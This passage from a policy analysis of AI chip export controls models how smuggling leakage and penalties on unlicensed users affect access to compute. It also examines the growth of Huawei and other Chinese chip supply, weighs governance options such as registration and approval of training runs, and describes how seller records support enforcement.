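| Unlicensed buyers' share with neither measure | 7.7% | 21.8% |
| Reduction from halving leakage | 1.35 points | 0.9 points |
| Reduction from stopping 30% of unlicensed use | 2.3 points | 6.5 points |
| Unlicensed buyers' share with both measures | 4.4% | 14.6% |

As supply spreads to other makers, halving leakage does less because fewer chips pass through the covered makers, while penalising users does more because there is more unlicensed use to stop. On these assumptions, halving leakage is the better measure only when the covered makers supply more than about 96% of chips.

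The world was close to that point at the end of 2025. In Voronoi's figures, which leave out smaller Chinese makers, Huawei supplied about 3% of the computing power and American designers the other 97%. If the smaller makers shipped about two-thirds as many chips as Huawei, in line with their unit sales in China in early 2026, and their chips were as powerful on average, the American share would be about 95%. The model therefore doesn't show which measure is better today, but it suggests that user penalties will become more valuable if China's share grows.

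In late 2025, the industry was shipping about 18 million H100-equivalents a year, so even a 7.7% share would be 1.4 million. A government that only wanted to stay ahead of a rival might accept that, but one trying to prevent every dangerous training run could not.

The value of one half for *a* is invented, and the true value depends on the buyer. It is close to one for a Chinese developer, which can compete for nearly all of Huawei's output, and close to zero for a small group in Texas. If *a* were 10% and covered makers supplied 90% of chips, halving leakage would save 1.35 points, compared with 1.1 for penalising users, so the supplier-side measure would be better.

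The model also assumes that penalties affect every unlicensed user, which is wrong when the users are abroad. American police cannot inspect a data centre in Inner Mongolia. If penalties applied only to leaked chips, they would save 0.8 points when covered makers supply 90% and 0.5 points when they supply 60%. In both cases, halving leakage would save more. The argument for punishing users as supply spreads therefore holds only if the government of the country where the rival chips are located takes part.

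In practice the variables also affect each other. A buyer that can no longer get smuggled Nvidia chips may order from Huawei, so stopping smuggling would reduce the total by less than the model predicts. If Huawei's chips became good and plentiful, fewer people would pay smugglers, and leakage would fall without extra enforcement. The model also treats all computing power as equally useful, although many developers would rather have one Nvidia chip than several Huawei chips with the same total speed. It counts only new chips, although buyers can also get old ones.

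### How fast supply is spreading

Chinese chipmakers gained a lot of market share at home in 2026. The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026) reproduces figures for the first half of the year that Reuters obtained from the research firm IDC.

| Maker | Chips shipped in China, first half of 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000, down 44% in a year | 34% |
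| Huawei | 572,000, up from just over 300,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | – | 7% |
| Cambricon | – | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | – | 4% |
| Hygon | – | 3% |
| All makers | 2,008,000 | 100% |

It is unclear whether Nvidia's total includes smuggled chips. Other estimates give Chinese makers a larger share. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) puts it above half, and TrendForce had predicted nearly 90% of the high-end market for the whole year. Growth forecasts also vary. IDC expects shipments of all AI accelerators in China to rise 19% in 2026, while Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, cites a TrendForce forecast of 83% for high-end chips. The firms are probably counting different products.

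Unit sales also exaggerate how far Chinese makers have caught up. Worldwide, Huawei's chips provided less than a twentieth as much computing power as Nvidia's in the last quarter of 2025. Many of the Chinese chips are for running finished models, while leading Chinese developers still train mainly on Nvidia's, according to Inc. Russia. Researchers elsewhere show little sign of switching either. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) found that citations of Huawei's Ascend 910 in open research rose 56% in a year, but only to 213, fewer than half as many as AMD's chips received.

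Huawei is trying to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that its networking technology will soon connect up to 100,000 chips in one cluster. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models. Huawei has also brought forward the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of 2027, and has promised new generations in 2028 and 2029, each with about twice the computing power of the last.

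Production is the main limit on Huawei's exports of AI chips. Peddie (2026) notes in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei has admitted it cannot keep up with demand. The company raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and blamed a shortage of components. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said it had no plans to export AI chips on a large scale because it could not meet demand even in China, though countries with an urgent need might get a few. Huawei has explored sales to Malaysia and Egypt, so it may become a serious alternative for foreign buyers once it has chips to spare.

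Huawei's unit shipments in China rose by a factor of up to 1.9 in a year. If that continued and each year's chips were also twice as powerful as the last year's, its total output would grow up to 3.8-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that 2.7 times as much AI compute was installed worldwide in 2025 as in 2024. As a rough projection, if both rates continued, Huawei would go from 3% of world supply at the end of 2025 to 10% in nearly four years and 40% in about nine. Other Chinese makers would bring those dates forward. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory would push them back, perhaps by much more.

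So far, supply has spread within China more than across the world. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips, and that their share had fallen over time. Chinese chip output was growing, but American companies' purchases were growing faster.

Supply also spreads in a different way when cloud companies design their own chips. Google's chips give it computing power equivalent to almost 4 million Nvidia H100s, about a fifth of the world's total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* forecasts that sales to outside customers will begin in 2026, which would reduce Nvidia's share of supply but not the share under American control. A regulator would then have to extend rules written around Nvidia, but not rules based on counting chips at the foundry.

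Alibaba designs AI chips and also provides them through its own cloud service, outside American control. More than 650 outside customers were using its Zhenwu chips this way by August 2026, according to Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026). These customers don't have to choose or install the chips, and Alibaba's engineers can adapt the software for them, which removes one of the main reasons to stay with Nvidia.

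Controls on new sales also do not cover the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's count does not subtract retired chips, but the stock tripled that year, so most of it is fairly new. Older chips are still useful too, since Rahman found that Nvidia's A100, the model before the H100, was often the best hardware for training across small, scattered sites because it is cheap and widely available and has a lot of memory for its speed.

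### Do controls speed up rival supply?

Critics say American restrictions are creating the competitor that will make the restrictions useless. Huang has said that they forced Nvidia to give up a Chinese market worth $50 billion to Huawei. The timing is consistent with his claim, since Nvidia's Chinese shipments fell by 44% in the same year that Huawei's nearly doubled. Epoch AI attributes Huawei's lead as a source of computing power in China to the pause in Nvidia's official exports after the controls on the H20. Each sale Huawei makes also gives it money for research and another customer with a reason to write software for its chips. DeepSeek has already published tools that help other developers use Huawei's Ascend 950.

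Defenders of the controls reply that the Chinese government wanted to replace Nvidia anyway. It requires companies to seek approval before importing even the chips that Washington allows. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter mainland China in large numbers, according to a Reuters report cited by Exame. Together, those chips have more computing power than a year of Huawei's output at its late-2025 rate.

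The shortage of components also supports the defenders of controls on chip sales. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, extra demand raises its prices and profits but does not immediately give China more chips. In that case, controls on lithography and memory limit Huawei's production while controls on chip sales increase demand for its chips. The effect on demand could still matter more in the long run, because profits pay for factories and experienced users improve the software.

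Both sides have an interest in their conclusions. Huang wants to sell more chips, and Chinese state media want to present American policy as a failure. The American government's position is mixed. When the November rule appeared, Trump said of chips below the most advanced level, "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing," as quoted in CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

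The evidence suggests that controls on chip sales have probably helped Huawei win customers sooner, but that China's access to memory and chipmaking machines matters more for how many chips it can make over the next few years. That judgement would change if CXMT or another Chinese company began to make high-bandwidth memory in large quantities, because extra demand could then lead to extra chips.

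### Four situations

As long as one group of allied countries makes nearly all advanced chips, the most effective controls are licensing sales and counting chips at the foundry. A refused buyer has few alternatives, and officials can check one supplier's records against another's. The system is most likely to fail because a supplier or its regulator overlooks misconduct by a valuable customer, as critics say happened with Megaspeed. An independent auditor with access to the records of TSMC, Nvidia and the server builders would reduce that risk. If the aim is to prevent dangerous training, the licences would also have to cover sales to buyers in the chipmakers' own countries.

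If two rival blocs each make enough good chips for their own needs, neither can control the other's developers by refusing to sell to them. Each government still controls the chip owners and cloud providers on its own territory. The most effective way to prevent dangerous training would then be for both sides to agree to enforce duties on those who hold and use chips, and to let each other inspect compliance. Such an agreement would most likely fail because one government hid a project of its own or refused inspectors. Each side could also win customers in countries outside the blocs by asking fewer questions. China and the United States are far from such an agreement. Beijing called the November rule "economic coercion" and promised to protect its interests.

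If instead millions of chips are already in use and the owners of many are unknown, licensing new sales would do little about those chips. Compulsory registration would help most, with an amnesty for owners who come forward and penalties for those who don't. If the world's stock of computing power tripled again in a year, a register of new chips would cover two-thirds of it by the end of that year, but would still omit older chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. The most likely failure is that owners of small clusters don't register, as most owners of assault weapons in New York did not. Officials should therefore start with the largest sites, which are easier to find and can train the largest models.

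The hardest case for a supplier-side control is a domestic developer that owns its chips lawfully and has registered every one. The developer may be about to start a dangerous training run even though no seller has broken a rule and no chip is missing. The most effective control in this case is a duty to get approval before large runs, backed by inspectors who can order a halt. One way to strengthen that duty, listed by Sastry and colleagues, is to require several parties to consent before a risky run can begin.

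Approval is most likely to fail because officials cannot tell which runs are dangerous or don't want to stop a company the country is proud of. Developers could also file false reports. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters that record how many operations it performs, which an inspector could compare with the developer's declaration. But its makers designed the counters to find faults, and he considers them the weakest kind of meter against a dishonest owner. They would be most useful for catching mistakes by a developer that is trying to cooperate.

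### How seller records and user penalties support each other

A prosecutor who finds 64 unregistered H200s in a warehouse has to prove who held them and what that person knew. Seller records can help with both. Nvidia could use its records to trace the serial numbers to the server builder that received the chips, and the builder could use its own to identify the next buyer. If the seller had included the registration duty in the sales contract, the buyer would struggle to claim it didn't know about the duty. Holland & Knight explain that exporters must be able to provide the customer information required by the November rule, so that information is already evidence of this kind.

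Penalties on users extend the control to chips that sellers can no longer track. Nvidia may not know about a server that someone stole or a bankrupt company sold at auction, but whoever runs it would still have to register it. Such penalties can also make sellers' records more accurate, because buyers who could be prosecuted for holding undocumented chips have a reason to refuse dealers who can't provide proper papers. Undocumented chips would then sell for less, and smugglers would have less to gain.

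More officials abroad could help to connect suppliers' duties with penalties on users. The United States is sending additional export-control officers to its embassies to look for smuggled chips, according to Mint. An officer who found that the chips in a Malaysian data centre did not match the seller's list could tell BIS and the Malaysian authorities. Malaysia could then punish the owner if its own law made false declarations a crime.

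Suppliers' records help prosecutors less as supply spreads to makers outside American control. American officials can demand records from Nvidia but not from Huawei, so to trace an unregistered Ascend chip they would have to depend on inspections, informants and help from a foreign government. Suppose, in the model, that the government has already halved leakage, and that good records let prosecutors stop 60% of the use of leaked chips instead of 30%. Unlicensed buyers' share would fall by a further 0.4 percentage points if covered makers supplied 90% of chips, but by less than 0.3 points if they supplied 60%.

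That is a reason to collect the records early. A register that began while American designers supplied about 95% of new computing power would list most of the world's large data centres and their owners. If Chinese chips later became common, many would probably go to data centres or companies already on the register. A government that waited until then would have to rely much more on owners to come forward.
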